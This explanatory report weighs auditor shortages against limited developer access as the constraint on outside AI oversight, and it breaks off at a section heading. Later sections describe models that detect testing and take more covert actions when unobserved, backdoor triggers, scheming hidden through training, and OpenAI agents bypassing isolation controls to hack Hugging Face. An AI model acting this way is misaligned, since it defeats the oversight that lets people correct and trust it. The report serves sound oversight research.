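# Shortages of auditor expertise and state capacity as a limit on AI oversight

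## What outside oversight needs, and how a shortage becomes the limit

External oversight of artificial intelligence means that outsiders, whether public officials or private bodies, check an AI developer's models, practices or claims. Most of it focuses on the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They make claims about safety and security, for example that a model could not help an amateur build a weapon, that a thief could not easily copy it, or that the company tested it before release in the way it describes. Most of the evidence for such claims is inside the company, so outsiders need the company's cooperation and considerable skill to check them.

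Access is what the developer lets an outsider see, use, ask and publish, and for how long. Capacity is what the outsider must bring: skilled staff, money, computing power ("compute"), test material, and procedures quick enough to use them. Researchers and officials disagree about which of the two limits oversight. Some argue that skilled people and capable public bodies are so scarce that wider access would change little. Others argue that developers withhold what outsiders need, so extra staff would only run more of the same shallow tests. A government that misjudges this could spend years seeking access that nobody has the staff to use, or train hundreds of specialists without getting them anything new to examine.

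*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is an assessment against stated claims or standards that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. Scoring a model on a set of hacking puzzles is an evaluation. An auditor might use that score but would also check whether the puzzles resemble real attacks and whether the company released the same model that it tested. An evaluator is a person or organisation that carries out evaluations or audits.

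Five evaluators and public bodies come up repeatedly in this field. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and reviews developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research focuses on testing models for deception. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests models, sometimes before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models and is the only regulator among the five.

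### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and states that it could not meaningfully help anyone develop a biological weapon. An outside team agrees to check. Before testing starts, the two sides have to agree on what the team will examine. According to Brundage and colleagues, they almost always do this in a confidential contract negotiated case by case, which takes time from senior staff and lawyers. The contract's scope also limits what the result can show. If it covers only the public version of the model, the team may correctly find that version harmless while one with fewer safeguards runs inside the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases like this, where a correct finding about the thing examined leads to a wrong conclusion about the company.

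Next the team needs access to the model, which comes in three levels, each including the one before. With black-box access, the team can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view inside the model, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning steps it writes out before it answers) or the probabilities behind its choice of words. White-box access lets the team examine everything in the model itself, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

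Brundage and colleagues use a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for training data, logs, internal documents and special versions of the model. This access may matter more than the weights for the weapons claim. The team can learn little about what knowledge a model contains if it refuses every question, so they would want a "helpful-only" version without the refusals. To grant any of this access, the developer also has to provide engineers' time, secured laptops or supervised rooms. In the closest arrangement, an outside assessor called an embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees.

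Designing the tests takes people who know the subject as well as people who know AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens, which may measure the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. Telling the two apart takes a biologist who also understands how evaluations go wrong. Test questions also have to be replaced, because they stop measuring anything once a developer has trained a model on them. In biology, the answer key may be too dangerous to publish, so other teams cannot simply borrow it.

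Running the tests takes compute and calendar time, which both depend on access as well as capacity. An evaluator can buy compute or a developer can supply it. The developer sets the length of the testing window, but a slow evaluator wastes some of it. Brundage and colleagues report that windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days. They add that evaluators lose some of this time to tight query limits, faults that appear only after hours of running, and mid-test model updates that invalidate earlier results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replicating a developer's own tests may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which are often difficult to get.

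Someone then has to interpret the results. A team's failure to get dangerous help from a model doesn't prove that nobody could. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Interpreting the results therefore means reading what the model did, looking for signs that it held back, and sometimes redesigning the test. This step relies on the team's most experienced people and is probably the hardest to contract out.

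An evaluator needs staff time and the developer's permission to publish a report. The developer usually wants to correct errors and protect secrets, and its contract may include a redaction right, which lets it remove specified information from the public report. Letting an outside group check the redactions can help. Brundage and colleagues describe a case in which METR read an unredacted safety document and could then say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

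The last step is to act on the findings. Developers sometimes do this voluntarily. For example, testing by UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems that the companies dealt with before release. If a developer declines, someone else needs the power to require action and the staff to use that power. That takes state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided, which here means hiring experts, running or supervising assessments, and enforcing the rules. A government can delegate much of the testing to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that it licenses or recognises to check developers against public standards, but it still needs people who can tell a good assessor from a bad one. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its system, and much of the work then has to be repeated.

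### The AI Assurance Levels

How much of this an assessment uses depends on how sure its readers want to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that explicit. They range from the lowest, where the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, to the highest, where the auditor assumes the company may be lying and tries to catch it. The paper's cost estimates below carry "very high uncertainty", and its readiness dates are guesses from January 2026.

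| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, chains of thought, a little internal information | Any deliberate concealment; abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, safety documents, compute records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
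| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

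The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledges that some other industries would not call work at this level an audit. Several contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have a stake in the field's growth.

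Higher levels in this scheme require both more access and more auditor capacity. AAL-1 needs a single organisation or a small team, whereas AAL-3 needs several accredited auditors committed for years. The two sides of the dispute could therefore both be right, about different levels. Brundage and colleagues think that existing talent could probably cover the lower levels broadly, but that outside organisations could not meet the demand if every developer asked for the highest level at once. More staff would also not always make up for limited access. An AAL-1 team of five hundred people, with queries to one model and a few documents, would still have no way to discover a training run that the company had hidden.

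### A model of the binding constraint

Economists call the shortage that matters most the binding constraint. Easing it would increase the amount of oversight, while easing only the other shortages would not. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An evaluator checks developers' safety claims. Developers give it enough access to check 40 claims a year. Its compute covers 30. It has six staff, who between them work 240 weeks a year, and each claim takes 12 of those weeks, so the staff can handle 20. The number of claims it actually checks is the smallest of the three:

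claims checked = min(claims open to it, claims its compute covers, staff weeks ÷ weeks per claim)

| Case | Access allows | Compute allows | Staff allow | Claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | 240 ÷ 12 = 20 | 20 |
| Developers open twice as many claims | 80 | 30 | 240 ÷ 12 = 20 | 20 |
| Staff doubles | 40 | 30 | 480 ÷ 12 = 40 | 30 |
| Deeper access halves the work per claim | 40 | 30 | 240 ÷ 6 = 40 | 30 |
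| Deeper access adds a third to the work per claim | 40 | 30 | 240 ÷ 16 = 15 | 15 |

The second row illustrates the capacity view. Developers grant more access, but the number of checks stays the same because no staff are free to use it. In the third row, the first three hires bring the staff to nine, enough to check 30 claims a year, which is ten more than before. The next three hires add no checks because compute has become the limit.

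In the fourth row, the developer opens no additional claims but gives the team better material on those already open, perhaps by supplying logs and a helpful-only model so that nobody has to spend weeks getting round refusals. The same six people can then check 30 claims, as many as if the evaluator had doubled its staff. So when a team is visibly short of staff, opening more claims at the same depth would not help, but better access to the claims already open still can.

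Deeper access could also reduce the number of claims a team can check, as in the last row, where the count falls from 20 to 15. Internal documents take time to read, weights take specialists to analyse, and working in a supervised room is slower than working in one's own office. The assurance levels suggest that such delays are common, since AAL-2 takes months and AAL-1 may take weeks. Oversight may not be worse as a result, because 15 claims verified against internal records may be worth more than 20 taken largely on trust. The model doesn't capture this difference, because it counts claims without measuring how well they were checked. It also assumes that one input cannot replace another, which is too strict, since automated testing lets an evaluator use compute in place of some staff time.

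### Three tests for which shortage binds

The idea comes from the study of why poor countries stay poor. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to advisers giving long lists of reforms to governments with limited political and administrative means. They proposed that a government start with the constraint whose removal would have the largest direct effect on growth. In their algebra, easing one distortion has a direct effect and a sum of side effects through all the other distortions in the economy. They advised reformers to go by the direct effect, because the side effects are nearly impossible to work out in advance. This advice does not fit AI oversight well. In the example above, deeper access has no direct effect on the number of claims open to the evaluator and helps only through its side effect on staff time.

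The diagnostic signs they used are easier to apply elsewhere. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) later systematised the method, and *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani) applied it to a similar question, whether a lack of skilled people is what holds a country back. Three signs also apply to oversight.

The first is a high price. If an input is the bottleneck, people should be willing to pay a lot for it. Brazil and El Salvador both had low savings and poorly schooled workforces, so a simple count would have suggested the same problem in both. Hausmann and colleagues looked at prices instead. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate, after inflation, was over 30 percent, and the wage gains from schooling there were about the highest in Latin America. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region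 and below-average returns to schooling. A shortage of savings was holding Brazil back, and a shortage of schooling possibly was too, while El Salvador's problem was something else. The Growth Lab, Hausmann's research group at Harvard, lists qualified employees among its examples of an input whose scarcity shows up in a high price.

A small number of specialists, even if it is only a few hundred worldwide, does not by itself show that capacity is what limits AI oversight. If capacity is the limit, we would expect high and rising pay for evaluators, posts that stay empty, and evaluators turning down access because they lack staff. If access is the limit, we would expect evaluators to make concessions to get it, such as agreeing to redaction rights, confidential terms, or a window of only a few days because the alternative is no access. We would also expect them to put spare staff to work on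 public models, much as El Salvador's banks, which had more funds than local borrowers wanted, lent in neighbouring countries. Pay is the less reliable sign because AI developers compete for the same people, so high salaries may reflect the developers' demand for talent more than what an oversight body could do with one more hire.

The second sign that an input is the limit is that output changes when the supply of that input changes. Brazil's economy grew when foreign finance was easy to get and slowed when it became scarce. In El Salvador, money sent home by emigrants rose sharply, but investment did not, because domestic saving fell by almost as much. If capacity is the limit on oversight, a developer that opens more models to evaluators should see few extra assessments, while an evaluator that hires more staff should complete more. If access is the limit, the same team should find more,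 or find different things, as soon as a developer gives it deeper access, and new hires without new access should add little beyond further black-box results.

This is the most informative of the three tests and the easiest to misread. A jump in findings after a developer grants deeper access could mean that access was the limit, but the same jump can occur in a team limited by staff, as the fourth row of the table shows. To distinguish the two, auditors need to record staff weeks as well as findings. Fewer weeks per claim would mean that access relieved a staff shortage. If the team found something that no amount of outside work could have revealed, such as a gap between the company's logs and its public account, that would mean access itself was the limit.

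The third sign is that people spend money and effort to get around the shortage. Brazil, short of domestic savings, borrowed abroad at very high interest rates until lenders saw it as close to bankruptcy. The Dominican Republic got around its own constraint with fairly modest reforms and grew fast for more than a decade, until a banking crisis in 2002 exposed its weak institutions as the next limit. If evaluators are short of capacity, we would expect them to subcontract, form consortia, borrow academics and automate whatever they can. If they are short of access, we would expect them to build substitutes for what developers will not show them.

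Brundage and colleagues describe both kinds of detour. Sharing out scarce experts is mostly a recommendation for the future, but the detours round missing access already exist: a tool that detects from outside when a company has altered its model, several projects that grade companies on their published safety documents, and security research that has to break a company's terms of use, for which they recommend legal protection. This slightly favours the access view. However, the test requires costly detours, and grading public documents is cheap compared with hiring a biologist.

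## The case that capacity is the limit

The usual argument that capacity is the limit is that assessing frontier models takes rare skills, AI developers pay the most for those skills, and public bodies hire and make decisions more slowly than companies release models. If developers gave outsiders more to examine, much of it would therefore go unexamined. Few people defend the whole argument, and most firmly hold one or two parts of it while also wanting outsiders to have more access.

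### Rare skills and high pay

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the skills needed by type of check. Reviewing a company's risk-management documents takes compliance auditors, whom other industries already train. Running a standard set of questions through a model takes machine-learning engineers. To find out whether a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, a team needs AI specialists and experts on that threat working together.

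They also asked 11 people at developers, regulators, universities and non-profits how many staff each task would need within one to three years if the risks turned out to be high. Estimates for having experts try to draw dangerous abilities out of a single model ranged from 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month. Estimates for reviewing the risk documents were one or two people for one to four weeks. Eleven guesses are thin evidence and the first range is wide, but the gap between the two tasks is large enough to suggest that the shortage mainly affects tests of dangerous abilities, and much less the checking of company procedures.

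The US government heard similar complaints in 2023, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) reported that commenters saw no adequate workforce for evaluating AI systems. NTIA itself recognised only "possible deficiencies" in the supply, resources and independence of evaluators, but elsewhere in the report it said without qualification that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind the pace of AI innovation. The number of outside evaluators has grown since the report was published in March 2024.

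The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies have so much more talent than government because they can pay much higher salaries, using money from investors who expect AI to take over everybody's job (transcript on openparliament.ca). He thought that fully correcting the imbalance would be "a pretty lengthy process". If he is right about where the money comes from, an ordinary rise in public salaries would not close the gap, because the companies can outbid it with money raised against future profits.

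In the same answer, however, Krueger called the companies' lack of transparency one of the main problems. He said that about five years earlier they had published most of their research, so outside researchers understood how the most advanced systems worked and could audit them better. This complicates the capacity argument, because if outsiders learn the job partly by seeing how the systems work, some of today's shortage of skill results from lost access. Stein and colleagues also note that access to information can help auditors develop competence.

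### Whether a public body could keep up

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case against relying on government auditors. The paper, written mostly by lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, examines four proposals for regulating AI: requiring companies to disclose information, register their systems, obtain licences, or undergo audits. For each, it assesses whether the necessary technical methods exist and whether an agency could run the scheme.

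They accept that auditors with no ties to the company are the most reliable, which seems to favour public auditors. But they call proposals for a federal body to enforce AI audits "unrealistic" unless the AI workforce and the pace of innovation change significantly. Their main example is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. It was building AI expertise and had long experience of investigating companies, but it lacked the technical and institutional capacity for a full auditing programme. They doubt that Congress would pay for one. Even if it did, they expect the shortage of technical talent in government to block the programme in the near term, citing a figure that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go to work in government.

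Slow decisions make this worse, because auditors need agreed standards to audit against. Guha and colleagues compare AI with fingerprint matching, which US agencies began researching in 1967. The first standard they mention came in 1986, though for much of that time there was little urgency. Even when policymakers urgently wanted fingerprint checks at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and decades of research already existed, officials did not begin collecting all ten fingerprints at every visa office and US airport until 2008. An earlier policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), estimated that the agency, criteria and standards for a licensing scheme would take "months, if not years" to establish. A frontier developer may release several models in that time.

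Guha and colleagues' discussion of disclosure best supports the idea that nobody would examine the extra material. Disclosure takes more work than it seems to. The company collects the information, but an agency has to know what to ask for, which is hard without AI expertise, and somebody has to check the answers. US food labels, for example, are full of information, but hardly anyone verifies what manufacturers print because the regulator now takes fewer random samples.

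Their other example concerns the government's own use of AI. About thirty Stanford students took over a year to compile a list of AI uses across federal agencies. A 2020 presidential order then required agencies to publish lists themselves, and at most half of those with known uses did so. The border agency at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. The government was describing its own systems, so no company was withholding information. It lacked staff, agreed definitions and someone to settle disputes. The example is good evidence of weak state capacity, but weaker evidence about whether a skilled team would leave a developer's internal records unread.

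The argument about government auditors also depends on how many systems they would have to cover. Guha and colleagues consider AI regulation in general, including software that screens job applicants, and warn that a federal regulator could face an "insurmountable volume" of systems. But only a few companies train frontier models, so Stein and colleagues conclude that there may be few enough audits for public bodies to be heavily involved, even if they work less efficiently than private firms. This fits Brundage and colleagues' view that talent would run short mainly at the highest assurance level.

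### How many people it would take

Stein and colleagues compared nine existing inspection systems to work out which checks a public body should do itself and how many staff it would need. The systems cover aircraft, medical devices, company accounts, securities, radio equipment, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All are American except the one for online platforms, which is European.

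They rated each industry on what they call criticality. An industry scores high if its risks are uncertain, if accidents could badly harm outsiders, if checking a company's claims is expensive, and if the auditor has to see sensitive information. They then looked at who designs the checks, gathers the evidence and judges it. In aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, which score high, public bodies are closely involved at every stage. Private parties do most of the checks on radio equipment and company accounts, where the stakes are lower and there are far more products or firms to check.

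Stein and colleagues used this to derive a procedure for AI. If a check is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. For less critical checks, the government should choose whoever already has the staff, expertise and access, or could build them most efficiently. They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks such as threats to national security, especially where testers need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms under public supervision could review company governance, do most security audits and run standard black-box tests. Governments would therefore do the work that requires the scarcest expertise.

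To estimate staff numbers for AI, they divided the number of public employees who do audit work in each American industry by that industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the US generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation has about 1,800 such staff and $63 billion in revenue, or 29 staff per billion dollars, which gives roughly 720 for AI. They left out defence contractors because they had no count of the government staff involved.

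| Industry | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Share who are technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio equipment | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
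| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

One paper estimates that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI if the risks remain high and the market stays concentrated. It recommends funding these auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees.

Stein and colleagues call the figures in the table rough first approximations. The nuclear estimate scales 40 people up to more than a thousand because it divides them by US spending on cybersecurity for nuclear plants, which is under $1 billion, rather than by the nuclear industry's revenue. Revenue is also an odd guide to how much auditing is needed. If the AI industry's revenue quadrupled, the estimated number of auditors needed would quadruple too, even if the same companies released the same number of models. The study also describes how other industries arrange their audits but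 doesn't measure whether those audits work.

Even if "hundreds" is about right, that supports the capacity view less than it seems to. US regulators already employ more than a thousand people to audit aircraft and a similar number for medical devices, so a government that wanted several hundred AI auditors could plausibly pay for them. Stein and colleagues add that public bodies have historically built the expertise they needed even when competing with private employers, although they may struggle to find niche skills quickly. The main difficulties therefore seem to be speed and specialisation. Stein and colleagues also stress that public auditors need extensive access to models and facilities.

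### Missing people and missing methods

Some of what looks like a staff shortage is a shortage of tests that work. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes a gap between the safety tests ("evals") needed to support rigorous claims and the tests available. Some tests did not exist. The EU's AI Act, for example, refers to models with "high impact capabilities", but nobody had yet specified which capabilities those were, so evaluators had to guess what to measure. The tests that did exist, which Apollo Research describes as spot checks, covered only a few of the ways harm might happen.

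More staff would fix some of this. Many of the 2,294 programming problems in SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, were badly specified or impossible to solve, which made the scores misleading. Skilled software engineers then checked samples by hand to produce a verified version. The work was expensive, but anyone with enough money and engineers could have done it.

Finding out the most a model can do is a different kind of problem. Apollo Research points out that evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they tried to bring out an ability, and no way to put an upper limit on a model's abilities. Developers test whether users can trick a model into answering harmful requests, yet users typically manage it within hours or days of release. Doubling the number of testers might uncover more tricks before release, but it would not show how many remained. Hiring more auditors would also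 not settle what score counts as passing. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, ask whether an AI system should pass an audit at 50, 80 or 81 percent.

Apollo Research thinks "more resources, people, and time" would solve these problems, so the lack of methods could be seen as an indirect result of a staff shortage. But the people needed are researchers who can invent tests, and nobody can schedule their results. Apollo Research estimates that running tests is often only a small part of the total effort, perhaps 10 percent, so a government that hires only enough people to run tests would often leave most of the work unstaffed.

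Wider access would not directly supply the missing methods either. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to develop tests on openly available models, which requires no developer's permission, and then transfer them to closed ones. Methods are also easier to share than staff. A good test that one team publishes can save work for every other team, although some tests are too sensitive to publish.

### Whether a mandate would create auditors

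One reply is that few people train as AI auditors because there are few such jobs. If the law required audits, developers would have to pay for them, and more people would learn to do them. Some who describe the shortage partly agree. Apollo Research noted that most testing rested on voluntary commitments, so there was little incentive to pay for tests or build them, and it expected stronger incentives to draw more people into the field. NTIA thought students might see from market demand that checking AI systems was a viable career.

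Defenders of the capacity view answer that auditors take years to train, and legal deadlines apply whether or not enough of them are ready. Faveri and colleagues, who study standards and auditing, wrote that the pool of AI auditors was far smaller than the demand and that governments could not assume there would be enough auditors for the audits they were planning. They also feared that training bodies would compete by offering quicker and cheaper certificates, which would increase the number of certified auditors but lower their quality.

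New York City's experience supports both sides. The city required employers by law to have their AI hiring tools audited for bias. Guha and colleagues report that a "cottage industry" of auditing companies appeared in response to such proposals, so demand did create suppliers. But the city twice delayed enforcement while it dealt with comments and questions about what the audits required, so firms were offering audits before anyone had settled what an audit should contain.

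Guha and colleagues also warn that this could take a long time, because accountants took several decades to begin forming a profession. But by their own account, audits of company finances go back to the mid-nineteenth century, and the United States standardised financial accounting only after regulators made audits compulsory for public companies, following the crash of 1929. The mandate seems to have sped up the profession's development. AI evaluators may also need less time than accountants did, because many can retrain from machine learning, security or biology. The objection is therefore probably right over five or ten years, but it is much less help to a regulator who has to check a model next spring.

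### Who says that auditors are scarce

Developers benefit if people believe that no outsider is qualified to check them. In its comments to NTIA, the software company Databricks argued that AI auditing was "not mature enough to support mandatory third-party audits". Anthropic told the agency that the talent for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) was inside private AI companies. That may well be true, but it is a result of those companies' own hiring.

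Groups with different interests describe the same shortage. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation told the European Commission that only a limited number of organisations were ready to audit large online platforms, and that many likely auditors had ties to the industry. Faveri and colleagues, and Guha and colleagues, work mainly at universities. Some groups other than the developers also have an interest in the matter. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, which told NTIA of a "substantial gap" between demand and supply, offers a certificate in AI governance. Apollo Research, which called for more funding for evaluations, does them for a living. But a company that wants to avoid audits and an evaluator that wants to do more of them have opposite reasons for reporting a shortage, so the shortage is easier to believe when both report it.

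Databricks used the shortage of auditors as a reason not to require audits, while Mozilla wanted a larger and more diverse pool of auditors and Apollo Research wanted governments to fund people to build tests. Developers could also ease the shortage, and Stein and colleagues ask them to share their expertise as well as access.

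## The case that access is the limit

Most people who think access is the limit accept that there are few evaluators. They argue that even these few can't fully use their skills, because developers decide which model they see, when and for how long they see it, and what they may publish.

### Restrictions that protect secrets and restrictions that don't

Developers usually justify limits on access by saying they need to protect secrets, some of which matter to the public as well as to the company. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Competitors could profit from its architecture, training methods or training data, and records of customers' conversations contain private information. Other limits do little to protect secrets. For example, an evaluator who receives a model five days before release learns much the same trade secrets as one who receives it thirty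 days before.

| Restriction | What it protects | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|
| No copy of the weights | The model, against theft | Secure rooms; remote tools that run tests without releasing the weights |
| No view of the architecture or training methods | Trade secrets | Confidentiality agreements |
| No training data or customer data | Trade secrets and privacy | Analysis on the developer's machines, with limits on what leaves them |
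| Late or short testing window | The release schedule | Earlier notice; a guaranteed minimum period |
| Approval before publication | Partly secrets, partly reputation | Narrow grounds for cuts; an outside check on them |
| Developer's choice of assessor or interviewees | Control over who looks and what they hear | Appointment by a regulator or another third party |
| No legal right to enter or test | The developer's freedom to refuse | Legislation |

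A company's right to approve a report before publication can protect its secrets, but may also let it remove embarrassing findings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They state at the start that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This makes the report easier for readers to judge, but they still depend on OpenAI having agreed to such terms.

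A developer's stated reason for restricting access may not show which kind of restriction applies. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects the employees whom the assessors may interview. An evaluator could test the stated reason by offering to work on the company's premises and machines, with nothing leaving the building. The obstacle was probably secrecy if the company agrees, and probably something else if it refuses.

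In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest that the other reason may be developers' fear that a thorough audit would expose poor performance, vulnerabilities or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. They think developers also fear leaks, which good security can largely prevent. Better security doesn't help with the fear of exposure, since audits are meant to find such problems.

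There are also more ordinary, practical obstacles to access. Giving outsiders a working model takes engineers' time, and a company that is rebuilding its own systems may struggle to keep the model running for them.

People who test public products without the company's permission risk legal action or losing their accounts. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop covered by Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology-policy blog, wanted "safe harbors", legal protections for outside testers. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, asked for both these protections and a talent pipeline.

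### What black-box tests can't establish

Black-box testers can prove that a failure exists by producing one, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one in every million ordinary requests (an invented figure). The chance that *n* random requests catch this at least once is

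1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

If a model fails on one in a million requests, an evaluator who sends 10,000 random requests has about a 1 percent chance of seeing a failure, and one who sends a million has about a 63 percent chance. A bigger budget can therefore help an evaluator find rare, scattered failures. But if the model has a backdoor, meaning that it misbehaves only after a particular trigger phrase, random requests will almost never contain the phrase, however many the evaluator sends.

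Black-box testers also can't examine the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses to discuss a pathogen, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if a user finds a way round the filter or a thief copies the model without it. Test results can also mislead if a developer knows the questions and corrects the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer.

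With white-box access to a model's weights, an evaluator can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards a harmful answer, and use this to search for attacks. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples. Several studies have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training. If a dangerous ability returns this easily, the safety training only hid it.

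Looking inside a model can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester could only collect conversations in which this didn't happen, but a white-box tester could check whether the model's internal state contains any sign of whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no such sign exists, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The methods for this are imperfect, and nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a whole large model.

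Access to documents and code can relieve a shortage of staff, because it saves evaluators labour as well as revealing more. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning a model properly may depend on settings that the developer spent weeks or months working out. An evaluator who receives those settings can skip most of that work.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what outsiders can learn from outputs alone. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and stresses that such access carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues themselves acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

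Some models now notice when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to claim that tests show how a system behaves in practice. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A black-box tester could not have run this experiment, because it involved editing the model's written reasoning.

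Even a model's written reasoning may not show whether it suspects a test. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview, which expressed this suspicion in 0.8 percent of cases, while tools that read its internal states found signs of it in 6.5 percent. These figures come from specific tests and tools, so they don't show how common the problem is in general. But they suggest that a larger team with only black-box access could collect many more results without knowing how far to trust them.

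### Dangers that arise before release

Even full access to a finished model may come too late. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concluded that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports the factual part of this argument. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, several models with reduced safeguards bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally, so an evaluator who waited for a release version could not have tested that model.

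It is less clear whether an embedded evaluator would have prevented the incident. OpenAI's own staff already had employee-level access, and the models still got out. An outsider might have asked for tighter controls beforehand or informed the public sooner, but doing either would have depended on their skill and authority as well as their access.

Others share the concern about models that only the developer has seen. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the gap between what companies have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen should not grow arbitrarily large. UK AISI has said that a more sophisticated approach is to test at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model in training overtakes the previous best.

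In July 2026, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* gave a more detailed argument for looking at training. It concerns "scheming", where an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend while hiding its intentions or abilities. Apollo Research thinks a finished model could hide scheming only if it is both good at judging when it can misbehave safely and too poorly understood for people to predict what it would have done in other situations. A version from earlier in training might still show signs that later training hides.

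Apollo Research proposes that outsiders test earlier versions of the model, called checkpoints, inspect the data and exercises used to train it, and review a record of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. The record matters because a series of sensible fixes can hide a problem. If a developer sees alarming reasoning and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing down what alarmed people. Someone who saw only the finished model could not tell how often this had happened.

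Much of this work could run alongside training, so it would not have to delay a release. But Apollo Research admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and that nobody knows how to test for it correctly "even with perfect access". Apollo also plans to do such assessments itself, so it has an interest in companies allowing them.

### METR's comparison of the two shortages

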